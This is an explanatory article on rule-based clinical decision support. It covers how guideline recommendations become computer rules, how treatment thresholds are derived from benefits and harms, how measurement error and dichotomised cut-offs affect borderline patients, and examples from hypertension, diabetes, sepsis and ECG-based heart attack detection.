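# Rule-based clinical decision support at borderline cases: thresholds, exceptions and expert judgement

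## How a clinical guideline becomes a rule that a computer runs

A clinical decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician, a call handler or the patient. For example, it may warn a doctor who prescribes penicillin to someone with a penicillin allergy. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first of these systems to the 1980s. Clinicians now mostly encounter them inside the electronic health record, the program in which they read notes, order tests and write prescriptions.

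Many of these systems are rule-based, meaning that they give advice by following explicit if-then rules that people wrote. The rules usually come from a clinical guideline, a document in which a committee of experts weighs the research on a condition and recommends what to do. The committee writes for clinicians, who can work out what a loose phrase means for a particular patient. A computer can't, so a programmer must either turn each loose phrase into a value that the computer can compare with another value or leave it out. This is most likely to affect patients close to a cut-off, the value at which a rule changes its answer, and patients with a decisive feature that the rule omits.

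### One recommendation, step by step

Few clinicians would dispute the general advice to treat high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. High blood pressure speeds up the loss of kidney function, and the usual first treatment is an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two related classes of drug that lower blood pressure and also protect the kidneys.

Guidelines differ on the blood pressure to aim for. KDIGO, an international group that writes kidney guidelines, suggested in 2021 that clinicians aim for a systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) below 120 mmHg, "when tolerated". Robles, Villa and Fici (2021) point out that this is a suggestion, not a recommendation, and that clinicians may treat less intensively when a patient has very limited life expectancy or gets symptoms as the pressure drops on standing up. *Management of hypertension in chronic kidney disease*, a 2025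 review, gives a target of below 130 for the latest American guideline and 120 to 129 for the European one. In England, *Quality statement 2* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the upper limit at 140. A patient at 135 is therefore above target under three of these guidelines but not the fourth, so somebody has to choose one before any programming starts.

A team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston chose a systolic blood pressure of 140 mm Hg as the threshold for an alert it built for 15 primary care practices. *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the alert. The alert's parts fit a general scheme that *Beyond the threshold* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2013) adopts from earlier work: input data, a trigger, an intervention, and the choices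 open to the user.

The input data were laboratory results, blood pressure readings, the medication list and the allergy list. The team then defined each condition in terms a computer could check. Chronic kidney disease meant two abnormal results, 90 days apart, within the previous two years. An abnormal result was an eGFR (a blood-test estimate of how fast the kidneys filter) between 16 and 59 or a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (a measure of protein leaking into the urine) above 30 mg/g. Uncontrolled blood pressure meant one clinic reading above 140 in the previous two years plus a high reading at the current visit.

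For a patient who met both definitions, the logic had five branches:

- no ACE inhibitor or ARB on the medication list: start lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, at 5 mg
- neither drug on the list, and a recorded allergy to ACE inhibitors: start losartan, an ARB, at 50 mg
- lisinopril on the list at less than 40 mg: raise the dose, for example from 5 mg to 10 mg
- an ARB on the list below its maximum dose: raise the dose
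- either drug already at its maximum: add hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic

The trigger was the clinician opening the patient's chart. The intervention was a box on the screen that explained why it had appeared, with two orders already ticked, one for the drug and one for a follow-up blood test. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the clinician had to accept the alert, put it off until the next visit, or dismiss it and give a reason before carrying on.

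Among 2,026 patients, systolic pressure fell over 180 days by 14.6 mmHg where clinicians got the alert and by 11.7 mmHg where they did not, a modest benefit. Pressure was controlled (below 140/90) in 50.4% of patients in the alert group and 47.1% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians in the alert group had also received an email asking them to pledge to follow the recommendations, so the benefit can't be attributed to the rule alone.

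Adding variables can make the advice fit individual patients better, but it also multiplies the branches, and someone has to keep every resulting message up to date. Jones and colleagues describe a diabetes system at Geisinger, an American health care provider, in which four input variables lead to 93 different messages.

### What drops out on the way

Words of degree are the first thing lost when a guideline becomes a computer rule. NICE uses "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. An if-then rule either produces a message or does not, so "consider" tends to become the same alert as "offer", or no alert. "Clinically significant" is harder to convert, because a computer needs a percentage before it can act on a clinically significant fall in kidney function. The programmer picks that percentage, and it is then applied as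 if a committee had set it.

Some clinical judgements have to be recorded as codes before a computer can use them. NICE's *Kidney conditions*, which adapts the blood pressure recommendation to measure the performance of general practices, excludes patients with moderate or severe frailty so that clinicians can treat them individually. A computer can exclude these patients only if their records mark them as frail, so practices have to run a tool such as the electronic frailty index on patients aged 65 and over and then check the result by other means.

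A program can misapply "unless contraindicated" when a patient's record is incomplete. In *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management*, Chen, Marple and colleagues (2016) coded an entire American heart failure guideline, nearly 80 pages and some sixty rules. One of its sentences recommends beta blockers for patients with a past heart attack or similar event and a weakly pumping heart. The coded version has conditions for the stage of disease, the history and the heart's measured output, and a last one that holds whenever the program finds no contraindication on record. Programmers call this negation as failure. Chen and colleagues count it as a strength, because the program can then give advice on incomplete records. But if a patient once reacted badly to the drug and nobody recorded it, the program treats the patient as having no contraindication.

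Other facts are recorded in a form that the rule cannot use. Before the Boston trial, Garabedian, Gannon and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered design of clinical decision support for management of hypertension*, worked through the alert with 20 primary care clinicians. Blood pressure readings that patients took at home appeared only in the free text of the notes. Clinicians also wanted to know where and when a reading was taken, and whether the patient was in pain or upset. The cut-off depends on the setting, since NICE treats 140/90 in the clinic as equivalent to 135/85 at home. The designers wrote that ideally no alert would appear for patients who were not taking the pills already prescribed, but clinicians often struggle to identify these patients.

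These gaps reappeared once the alert was live. Clinicians who dismissed it typed reasons such as "home BP excellent" and "white coat syndrome", meaning blood pressure that rises in front of a doctor. Another wrote "Never met him yet", objecting to when the alert appeared. The designers knew that clinicians would prefer to see it later in the visit, after talking to the patient and repeating the measurement. But they triggered it when the chart was opened because no other step was common to every clinician's workflow and still allowed them to prescribe.

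When an alert fails to appear because data are missing, a clinician can't distinguish it from an alert that isn't needed. *Improving CKD Screening and Care in Diabetes Using Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Tandy and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a health system around Portland, Oregon, that recommended a kidney-protecting drug to patients with diabetes and heavy protein loss. At first it appeared for only 21% of the patients it was meant for. The rule required a diagnosis of kidney disease on the patient's problem list, and many patients whose laboratory results showed damaged kidneys had no such entry. When the team removed that requirement, the figure rose to 48%. Other patients had no recent test result. Park and colleagues found the fault only because they reviewed the patients who should have had an alert.

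### Forms of decision support

Clinicians complain most about alerts, but decision support takes other forms. An order set is a ready-made bundle of tests and treatments for one condition, which the clinician opens and edits. A risk score combines several facts into one probability. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's chance of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years, and NICE recommends offering a statin to people with type 2 diabetes whose score is 10% or more. On telephone triage lines such as England's NHS 111, a call handler, usually without clinical training, reads out scripted questions, and each answer determines the next question until the script ends in an ambulance, an appointment or advice to stay at home.

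QRISK3 also shows that a system can combine rules with a learned model. In a learned model, a program estimates the connection between the data and the advice from the records of past patients, so nobody has to write it. Statisticians estimated the weights in QRISK3 this way, while a committee chose the 10% threshold at which the advice changes. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that reads and writes ordinary language, can use the guideline's prose and the free text of the notes without a coded rule, which avoids some of the losses above but introduces other errors. Purely rule-based systems descend from medical expert systems, in which researchers tried to record a specialist's knowledge. Their great advantage is that anyone can read the rule and find the line that produced the advice.

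### How much authority the rule has

The same rule can constrain a clinician to different degrees. The least restrictive software only displays information, such as a graph of blood pressure over time. Advice recommends an action, while a default sets it up in advance, so the clinician has to undo it to choose otherwise. A mandatory step blocks the work until the clinician responds. The Boston alert combined advice, a default and a mandatory step, but it required clinicians only to respond, not to prescribe.

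Payers also use rules to score practices. General practices in England can earn money through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a voluntary scheme that covered 98.3% of them in 2025-26, according to NHS Digital. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) has a section on hypertension but none on kidney disease. It awards up to 38 points according to the share of patients with hypertension, aged 79 or under and without moderate or severe frailty, whose last blood pressure reading in the past year was 140/90 or less. Points start at 40% of patients and reach the maximum at 85%. A practice at 70% earns (70 − 40) / (85 − 40) × 38, or about 25 points. At the 2025-26 value of £225.49 a point, that is roughly £5,700 before an adjustment for the size of the practice. A computer extracts the data, and only coded entries count. NICE's target is less than 140/90, so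 a patient at exactly 140/90 meets the payment scheme's target but not NICE's.

NICE stresses that its guidelines are not binding. Its standard text says that professionals must take a guideline fully into account, but that "it is not mandatory to apply the recommendations" and the guideline does not override their responsibility to decide what suits the individual (reproduced on the ME Association's *Professional Responsibility* page). NICE's *Tools and resources* acknowledges that a recommendation will sometimes be inappropriate for a particular patient. NICE also explains that patients have a legal right to treatments approved in its technology appraisals, but not to what its guidelines recommend. When a newspaper reported that doctors "must" send obese patients to cookery classes, NICE's director of guidelines replied that its recommendations "never instruct" a doctor to do anything (Baker,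 2017, *Guidelines, not tramlines*).

The payment scheme also allows departures. A practice can take a patient out of the count with a "personalised care adjustment", for instance because the treatment is unsuitable, the patient has declined it, or the patient has not answered invitations. NHS England expects unsuitability to be the main reason and forbids blanket use. The adjustment rate in 2025-26 was highest for the chronic lung disease indicators, at 28.5%. The scheme therefore does not force clinicians to treat everyone to target, but a departure has to be coded, justified and reviewed, while following the target requires only the reading.

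It is hard to tell from the official texts whether this changes behaviour. At *NICE round table, June 2017* (2017), a discussion organised by Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, one participant reported knowing many colleagues who had become more reluctant to deviate from guidelines after being questioned for tailoring care to a patient. Another replied that without guidelines the lawyers would instead ask why the doctor had missed a paper in a medical journal. These are anecdotes, but the first describes a plausible way for optional advice to become a rule in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

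### Counting a rule's hits and misses

To judge how well a rule picks out patients, one must count both the patients it misses and the people it wrongly flags. *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records* tested rules that find people with high blood pressure in records from Indiana. A reviewer read 233 charts and judged that 167 of the patients had the condition. The simplest rule flagged anyone with at least one coded diagnosis of it.

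| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 78 | 4 | 82 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 62 | 151 |
| Total | 167 | 66 | 233 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test or rule flags. This rule flags 78 of 167, or 47%, so it misses more than half of them. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged, here 62 of 66, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 78 of 82, or 95%.

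A broader rule in the same study flagged 200 patients. It caught all 167 with hypertension and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 66, for a sensitivity of about 100%, a specificity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 83.5%. The choice is similar for kidney disease. According to *Development and validation of algorithms to identify patients with chronic kidney disease*, diagnosis codes miss many patients because early disease has no symptoms and clinicians overlook it, while laboratory cut-offs flag more patients than specialists do when they read the charts.

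Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is among the patients. In the Indiana sample, 72% had hypertension, far more than in most groups. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 people had it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The simple rule would flag 47 of the 100 and about 55 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The broad rule would flag all 100 and 450 people without hypertension, and its positive predictive value would fall from 83.5% to 18%.

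## Diagnostic cut-offs: what they are for and what they discard

A person with a systolic pressure of 141 mmHg has nearly the same risk of a stroke as a person at 139. Risk rises smoothly with blood pressure, as it does with blood sugar and age, and most measurements have no value at which healthy people become sick. Doses can vary, but a patient either starts a drug or does not, so the decision has to change from no to yes at some value, which a cut-off fixes in advance.

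### Weighing benefit against harm

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out in 1975 where the answer should change when a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease and has no further test to order. Treating someone who has the disease does a certain amount of good, B, after subtracting side effects. Treating someone who does not have it does a certain amount of harm, H. Both must be in the same unit, such as years of healthy life. If the probability of disease is p, treating brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H, so it is worth doing when

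p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p = H / (H + B). This is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm.

Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit of 9 units, and treating one who doesn't causes a harm of 1. The treatment threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. It is low because the benefit of one useful treatment makes up for the harm of nine needless ones. For a patient with a 15% probability of disease, the expected gain from treating is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and the expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the doctor should treat.

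The same harm may matter three times as much to another patient, such as a violinist offered a drug that can cause a tremor. H is then 3, and the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. At a 15% probability of disease the expected gain is still 1.35, but the expected loss is 2.55, so the doctor should not treat, even though the disease, the evidence and the drug are the same for both patients. Böttcher and Felder (2025) let both benefit and harm vary between patients in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, pointing out that Pauker and Kassirer assumed the same values for everyone.

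In practice, the risk at which treatment makes sense can differ widely between patients. People who have had a blood clot in a vein usually take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding, for three to six months, then decide whether to continue. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) works through this decision using figures from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. Clots returned in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of patients on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug added a 4.8% risk of bleeding. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, continuing makes sense if the risk of another clot is above 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Guidelines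 class a 3% risk of recurrence as low, yet at 3% the drug is right for some of these patients and wrong for others.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula uses both the probability of disease and its consequences. When the "disease" is the event that the drug prevents, such as the second clot in the same example, it is easy to count the event in both places. Doing so here gives a threshold of 83%, far above anything doctors use. Djulbegovic and his co-authors avoid this by taking the patient's tendency to clot as certain and calculating a threshold for the risk of the event.

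It may seem that a statistician could find the best cut-off from patient data alone, for instance by choosing the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show what goes wrong, using a model called ADNEX that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They scored each outcome by the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, and 5 for a needless operation. Detecting a cancer therefore brings a benefit of 80, a needless operation does a harm of 5, and the threshold is 5 / 85, or about 6%. Applying their sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer, gives these approximate numbers:

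| Cut-off | Cancers missed | Benign tumours flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 |

The 31% cut-off makes the fewest errors, but it misses 41 more cancers than the 6% cut-off to avoid 141 needless operations, and by the scores above it does more than twice as much damage. Choosing a cut-off by counting errors assumes that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. The right cut-off can also differ between hospitals, because H is larger where the waiting list for specialist surgery is long and each needless referral delays somebody who needs the operation.

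### When a test is worth doing

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's second paper on the subject, adds testing to the doctor's options. The doctor can now leave the patient untreated, treat at once, or test and act on the result. This requires two thresholds, both found by the same kind of calculation. In what follows, Se is the test's sensitivity, Sp is its specificity, and T is the harm or cost of the test itself.

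Start with a patient whose probability of disease is below the treatment threshold and who would go untreated without a test. Testing helps if the patient is sick and the test detects it, a gain of p × Se × B. It hurts if the patient is healthy and the test wrongly flags them, a loss of (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H, and T is lost either way. Gain and loss balance at the testing threshold:

((1 − Sp) × H + T) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B)

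A patient above the treatment threshold would get the drug without a test. Here the test helps by sparing healthy people the treatment, a gain of (1 − p) × Sp × H, and hurts by wrongly reassuring sick ones, a loss of p × (1 − Se) × B, plus T. These balance at the test-treatment threshold:

(Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

A doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the testing threshold. If the probability is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave it high enough to justify the drug.

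With B = 9, H = 1 and a free, harmless test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, the thresholds are 1.2% and 50%. If the test does a tenth as much harm as a needless treatment, the thresholds narrow to 2.4% and 44%, so fewer patients should be tested. Designers of decision support sometimes build a similar middle range, or grey zone, into a rule. For cases in this range, the rule gives no verdict and prompts for more data or a clinician's review.

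A good test can also lead patients with different values to the same decision. Without a test, the violinist and the first patient needed opposite decisions, though both had a probability of 15%. Both should have the free test, because a positive result raises the probability to 61%, above both their thresholds, and a negative result lowers it to 2%, below both.

### Readings near a cut-off

Rules in electronic health records rarely use probabilities. More often, they compare one measurement with a cut-off, and measurements vary. Suppose the cut-off is 140 mmHg and readings differ from the patient's true average by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A patient whose true average is 138 has about a 40% chance of a reading of 140 or more, since that requires an error of only +2. A patient whose true average is 155 has about a 3% chance of a reading below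 140, since that requires an error below −15.

Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation to 4. The average for the patient at 155 is then almost never below the cut-off, but the average for the patient at 138 is still on the wrong side about 31% of the time. Extra readings therefore help least for patients near the cut-off, whose classification is most uncertain.

A standard deviation of 8 is a modest assumption. *Blood Pressure Variability and Cardiovascular Risk*, an analysis of a statin trial in older people, reports an average standard deviation of 13.6 in a patient's systolic pressure between visits. With that much variation, the patient at 138 reads 140 or more 44% of the time, and the patient at 155 reads below 140 about 13% of the time. *The case for home monitoring in hypertension* reports that even when trained nurses took the readings in a clinical trial,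 some patients' results two weeks apart differed by as much as 30 mmHg with no change in treatment.

Survey data from Bangladesh show the same concentration of errors around the cut-off. Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, compared the first of three readings with the average of the next two in 9,275 adults. Average systolic pressure fell by only 1.2 mmHg, but the share of people at or above 140/90 fell from 21.0% to 17.3%. Among those whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg above the cut-off, 46% dropped below it, compared with 0.4% of those who were at least 20 above. Some of that drop is regression to the mean. People selected for a high first reading include many whose measurement error was upwards, and their next reading will tend to be lower whatever their true pressure.

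Repeating a blood pressure measurement does not remove errors that every reading shares. Four readings on the same faulty device, or from a patient who has just climbed the stairs, will all be wrong in the same direction. *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement* found differences of about 13 mmHg in systolic pressure between devices, and of up to 7 or 8 mmHg between readings before and after rest.

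These errors matter less than the percentages suggest, provided the cut-off is in the right place, because the net gain from treating, (B + H) × (p − threshold), shrinks to zero at the threshold. With a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, treating a patient at 9% by mistake loses 0.1 units, while failing to treat a patient at 60% loses 5. But treating the violinist at 15%, because the rule uses a 10% threshold for everyone, loses 1.2 units, and extra readings would not prevent it. Putting a patient on the wrong side of the line also does more harm when the label itself has consequences, such as a lifelong diagnosis or higher insurance premiums.

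### What a yes or no leaves out

A rule that turns a measurement into a yes or no discards how far the measurement was from the cut-off. The Boston kidney alert accepted any eGFR from 16 to 59, so it grouped a patient at 58 with one at 17, who is close to needing dialysis, but not with one at 60.

Medical researchers also split measurements at cut-offs when they analyse data. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a measurement at its median, with half the patients above and half below, weakens a study as much as throwing away a third of its data. A study of 300 patients would be about as informative as one of 200 that kept the original numbers. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* adds that the loss grows when the split is further from the median, as clinical cut-offs often are.

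Altman and Royston give an example from primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A model that used the actual level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, explained 31% more of the variability in the data than one that used only "high" or "low". Splitting a measurement into two groups also hides the shape of its relation to risk, so it cannot show that risk is high at both ends of a scale, as it is for blood sodium. They consider it worst to try many cut-offs and keep the one with the most impressive result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups and often produces a finding by chance.

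Wynants and colleagues conclude that if a system needs risk groups, its designers should divide patients by the final estimate of risk and leave the inputs as numbers. A score such as QRISK3 can use the blood pressure itself and apply a cut-off only to the final estimate, whereas a checklist of yes-or-no criteria loses information at each criterion.

The old definition of severe sepsis was a checklist of that kind. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. To be diagnosed with severe sepsis, a patient needed an infection, a failing organ and at least two of four signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing or white blood cell count). Kaukonen and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, tested the two-sign requirement on records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand between 2000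 and 2013. Of nearly 1.2 million patients, 109,663 had an infection and organ failure. The requirement excluded 13,278 of them, about one in eight.

The signs did help predict death. In the study's last year, 9.3% of the excluded patients died, which is still a high rate, compared with 18.3% of those with two or more signs. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds of death rose by about 13% with each additional sign. They did not rise more sharply at two signs, as they should have if two marked a real boundary. The study was retrospective and covered only patients already in intensive care, so it cannot show how the requirement worked in an emergency department, where staff have to pick out sepsis among many people with a fever. Replacing the signs with a learned score would not remove the problem of choosing a cut-off, since a program such as the Epic sepsis model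 also sends its alert at a chosen value.

The effects of cut-offs can also show up in death rates. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to train a model that estimates a separate curve of the risk of death for each measurement, adjusting for the others. Without treatment, risk should change smoothly, so they looked for sudden jumps and for places where risk falls as a measurement gets worse. In intensive care at a Boston hospital, patients with a blood sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Risk started to fall at 150, where doctors also gave more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail, risk peaked at 3 to 5 mg/dL and then dropped, while the use of continuous dialysis increased sharply at 3 and again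 at 6.

Lengerich and colleagues attribute the jumps to doctors treating aggressively above a round number and too little just below it. That is plausible, and if it is right, some patients below the number would benefit from earlier treatment. The data cannot prove it, because patients on either side may differ in ways the records do not capture and few patients have extreme values. They say that only prospective studies could settle the question. Some jumps, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, faded over the three decades of records, but the one at 80 remained.

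### The value judgement inside 6.5%

Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes mainly with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. A result of 6.5% or more means diabetes. This threshold comes from a 2009 report by an international expert committee. *Will ‘Computable’ Clinical Guidelines Be Compatible with Personalised Care?* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2024) traces how the committee arrived at it.

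The committee relied on retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that diabetes causes. In data on about 28,000 people from nine countries, moderate retinopathy was very rare below an HbA1c of 6.5% and clearly more common from that level up. The figures Dowie and colleagues cite are 0.7% of people at 6.0%, 2.6% at 6.5% and 4.3% at 7.0%. The committee said it had weighed the "stigma and costs of mistakenly identifying individuals as diabetic" against the small consequences of a late diagnosis. It was trading off H against B, and it supplied both values itself. Someone who dreads losing their sight and does not mind the label might prefer a cut-off of 6.0%, while someone whose job depends on not having the diagnosis might prefer 7.0%.

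Dowie and colleagues argue that this preference is hidden once the number is part of a definition. NICE tells doctors to agree an individual HbA1c target with each patient and to consider their preferences, but by then the diagnosis has already settled part of the question. This matters especially for software, because other rules start from the diagnosis. For example, NICE's statin recommendation for people with type 2 diabetes does not apply to a patient with an HbA1c of 6.4% unless another test leads to the diagnosis.

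Some evidence supports the committee's cut-off. Butler, English and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing type 2 diabetes using Hemoglobin A1c*, pooled studies of people not known to have diabetes and found retinopathy in 3.4% of those with HbA1c below 6.0%, 2.3% of those from 6.0% to 6.4%, and 7.8% of those at 6.5% or above. That looks like a real change in risk somewhere near 6.5%. Kidney damage rose more gradually across the same groups, from 7.1% to 9.6% to 17.1%, with wide margins of error. It would have given the committee no obvious place to draw the line, so the decision to focus on eye disease was itself a judgement. Results also vary between populations. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes* cites a French study that put the best cut-off for predicting retinopathy at 6.0%.

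Dowie and colleagues would like decision support to show the likely consequences of several cut-offs, from 5.5 to 7.5, and let the patient choose. This would work better for treatment than for diagnosis. If each patient had a personal definition of diabetes, nobody could count the people who have it or apply trial results to them.

### The case for keeping cut-offs

Without a written cut-off, doctors use unwritten ones, and these differ a great deal. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which doctors start treatment. When researchers asked directly, health professionals in Rwanda put it at 52.5% on average and those in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh at 25%. Thresholds calculated from the benefits and harms of treatment were mostly 2% to 3%. A typical professional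 in the South Asian group would therefore treat a patient with a 30% probability of tuberculosis, as would a doctor who followed the calculations, but a typical professional in Rwanda would not.

De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors feel worse about a death they cause by treating than about one they allow by not treating, and that the formula also omits pressures such as scarce resources. So the gap does not prove the doctors wrong. Their thresholds also moved in a sensible direction. In hypothetical cases of patients with HIV, South African clinicians' answers implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis and almost 80% for a stable one. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar pattern among 41 physicians who read cases of lung clots and leukaemia: fewer chose to treat as the ratio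 of benefit to harm fell. Clinicians seem to know which way a threshold should move but disagree about where it is. A shared number removes the disagreement, but it also removes their adjustments unless someone writes those into the rule.

Cut-offs also save time. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer continuous risk estimates, but accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action help in emergency care, where there is often no time to discuss a risk of 23% with the patient. Lengerich and colleagues likewise do not want to abolish simple scores, which make assessment quick and consistent under pressure. Cut-offs may also help when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study from a coronary care unit, argues that a model fitting a full curve can become unstable when the data include few deaths, so a cut-off chosen in advance may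 be the safer compromise.

A fixed cut-off also allows audit, because a health service can count how many patients have a blood pressure above 140 and ask why. It could not do this if every doctor used a different standard. However, the count depends on accurate readings. Shaughnessy (2012), summarising research for family doctors, reports an error rate of more than 20% when a single measurement is used to decide whether a patient's blood pressure is under control. Powers, Olsen and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring blood pressure for decision making and quality reporting*, warn that quality measures based on one clinic reading may misclassify a large proportion of patients. England's payment scheme for general practices uses the last reading of the year. Misreadings in opposite directions partly cancel out in a practice's total, but a patient whose reading is wrongly high may still be given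 another drug to meet the target.

The strongest argument for cut-offs is that most patients are not near one. If a rule treats everybody above 10%, it gives the violinist the right answer whenever her probability of disease is below 10% or above 25%, and the same goes for anyone whose threshold lies between those figures. A crude rule can therefore do good on average. The Boston alert used 140 for everyone and lowered systolic pressure by about 3 mmHg more than usual care. An average like this can show a benefit even when the advice was wrong for some patients between 10% and 25%, because their losses are few and everyone else's gains outweigh them.

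## Four kinds of borderline case and how a literal rule fails at each

A patient can be far from every cut-off and still be a borderline case. The term covers anyone for whom a small change in measurement, context or values would change the right decision, and anyone whom the rule describes badly. Rules go wrong for these patients in four main ways, and each needs its own remedy:

- The patient's value lies so close to the cut-off that a small error puts it on the wrong side.
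- The rule measures a sign that is only loosely connected to the disease.
- The decisive fact has no place in the rule, or the information does not fit the form that the rule accepts.
- Two rules give opposite advice, or the patient does not share the values built into the rule.

One patient can run into several of these at once, as the death of a one-year-old boy in Cornwall will show.

### A value close to the cut-off

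A 62-year-old man came to a Swedish emergency department with chest pain, and researchers later classed him as having had a blocked heart artery. An AI program had scored his electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program reports a blocked artery only above 0.50, so it did not report one. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026), a study of the program, includes his ECG as an example.

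The remedy for such a near miss is to measure again, as with blood pressure. Repeating an ECG reduces random error and may also show a blockage that the first recording did not, because a clot can grow or dissolve within hours. Carvalho, Belzer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, tested the same program on 224 high-risk patients, 129 of whom had a blocked artery. The program missed 42% of the blockages on the first ECG and 34% when it also had the later ECGs.

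That is a useful gain, but it leaves a third of the blockages undetected, probably because most missed patients score far below the cut-off, as they did in the Swedish data. At a cut-off of 0.50, the program missed 224 of 467 blocked arteries. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would have caught only six of those 224 and added 26 false alarms. Of the missed patients, 167 scored 0.05 or less, so a slightly different reading would not have moved them above the cut-off.

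Repeating a measurement also does not help when the value is already exact, as with a patient's age. A rule that changes on a birthday therefore needs another safeguard, such as a grey zone around the birthday in which a clinician decides.

### A rule that measures the wrong sign

Most heart attacks happen when a clot forms in one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. If the clot blocks the artery completely, the muscle beyond it starts to die, and the patient needs a cardiologist to reopen the artery within about two hours. If some blood still gets through, there is usually more time. An emergency doctor cannot see the artery, so the decision to hurry depends heavily on the ECG.

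The ECG rule concerns the ST segment, a short stretch of the trace after the main spike of each heartbeat. A complete blockage of a coronary artery often lifts this segment above the baseline. The criteria require a lift of at least 1 mm on the paper in two neighbouring leads, which are views of the heart from different angles. Two leads over the front of the chest have higher cut-offs: 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. If a patient meets the criteria, doctors diagnose an ST-elevation heart attack and urgently reopen the artery. Other patients with symptoms generally wait for blood tests.

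The criteria set exact thresholds in millimetres, but the danger to the patient comes from the blockage, and the measurement does not always show whether an artery is blocked. Lindow and colleagues cite reports that about a quarter of patients with the supposedly less urgent type of heart attack have a completely blocked artery. The scoping review *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* reports that the criteria have a sensitivity of 44% to 72%.

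Meyers, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of standard contemporary ST-elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiogram criteria*, looked at the blockages that ought to be easiest to find. They took all 53 patients in an earlier 808-patient study who had no blood flow through the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart. In 20 of the 53 (38%), no ECG before the procedure met the criteria. Sixteen of these 20 had had at least two ECGs, so repeating the test had not solved the problem.

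An expert in ECGs of blocked arteries then read the recordings without knowing the outcomes, and the researchers ran the AI program Queen of Hearts on each patient's first ECG. The expert and the program each identified a blockage in all 20 patients from the first recording. Judged by blood tests and by how well the heart pumped afterwards, these patients had about as much heart damage as those who met the criteria, but they waited longer for treatment.

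So the trace contained information that the rule did not use. A closing artery can change other parts of the trace, and early on the only sign may be an unusually large T wave, the bump that follows the ST segment. Someone who reads the whole trace can use this sign, but a rule that measures only the height of the ST segment cannot, whatever its cut-off.

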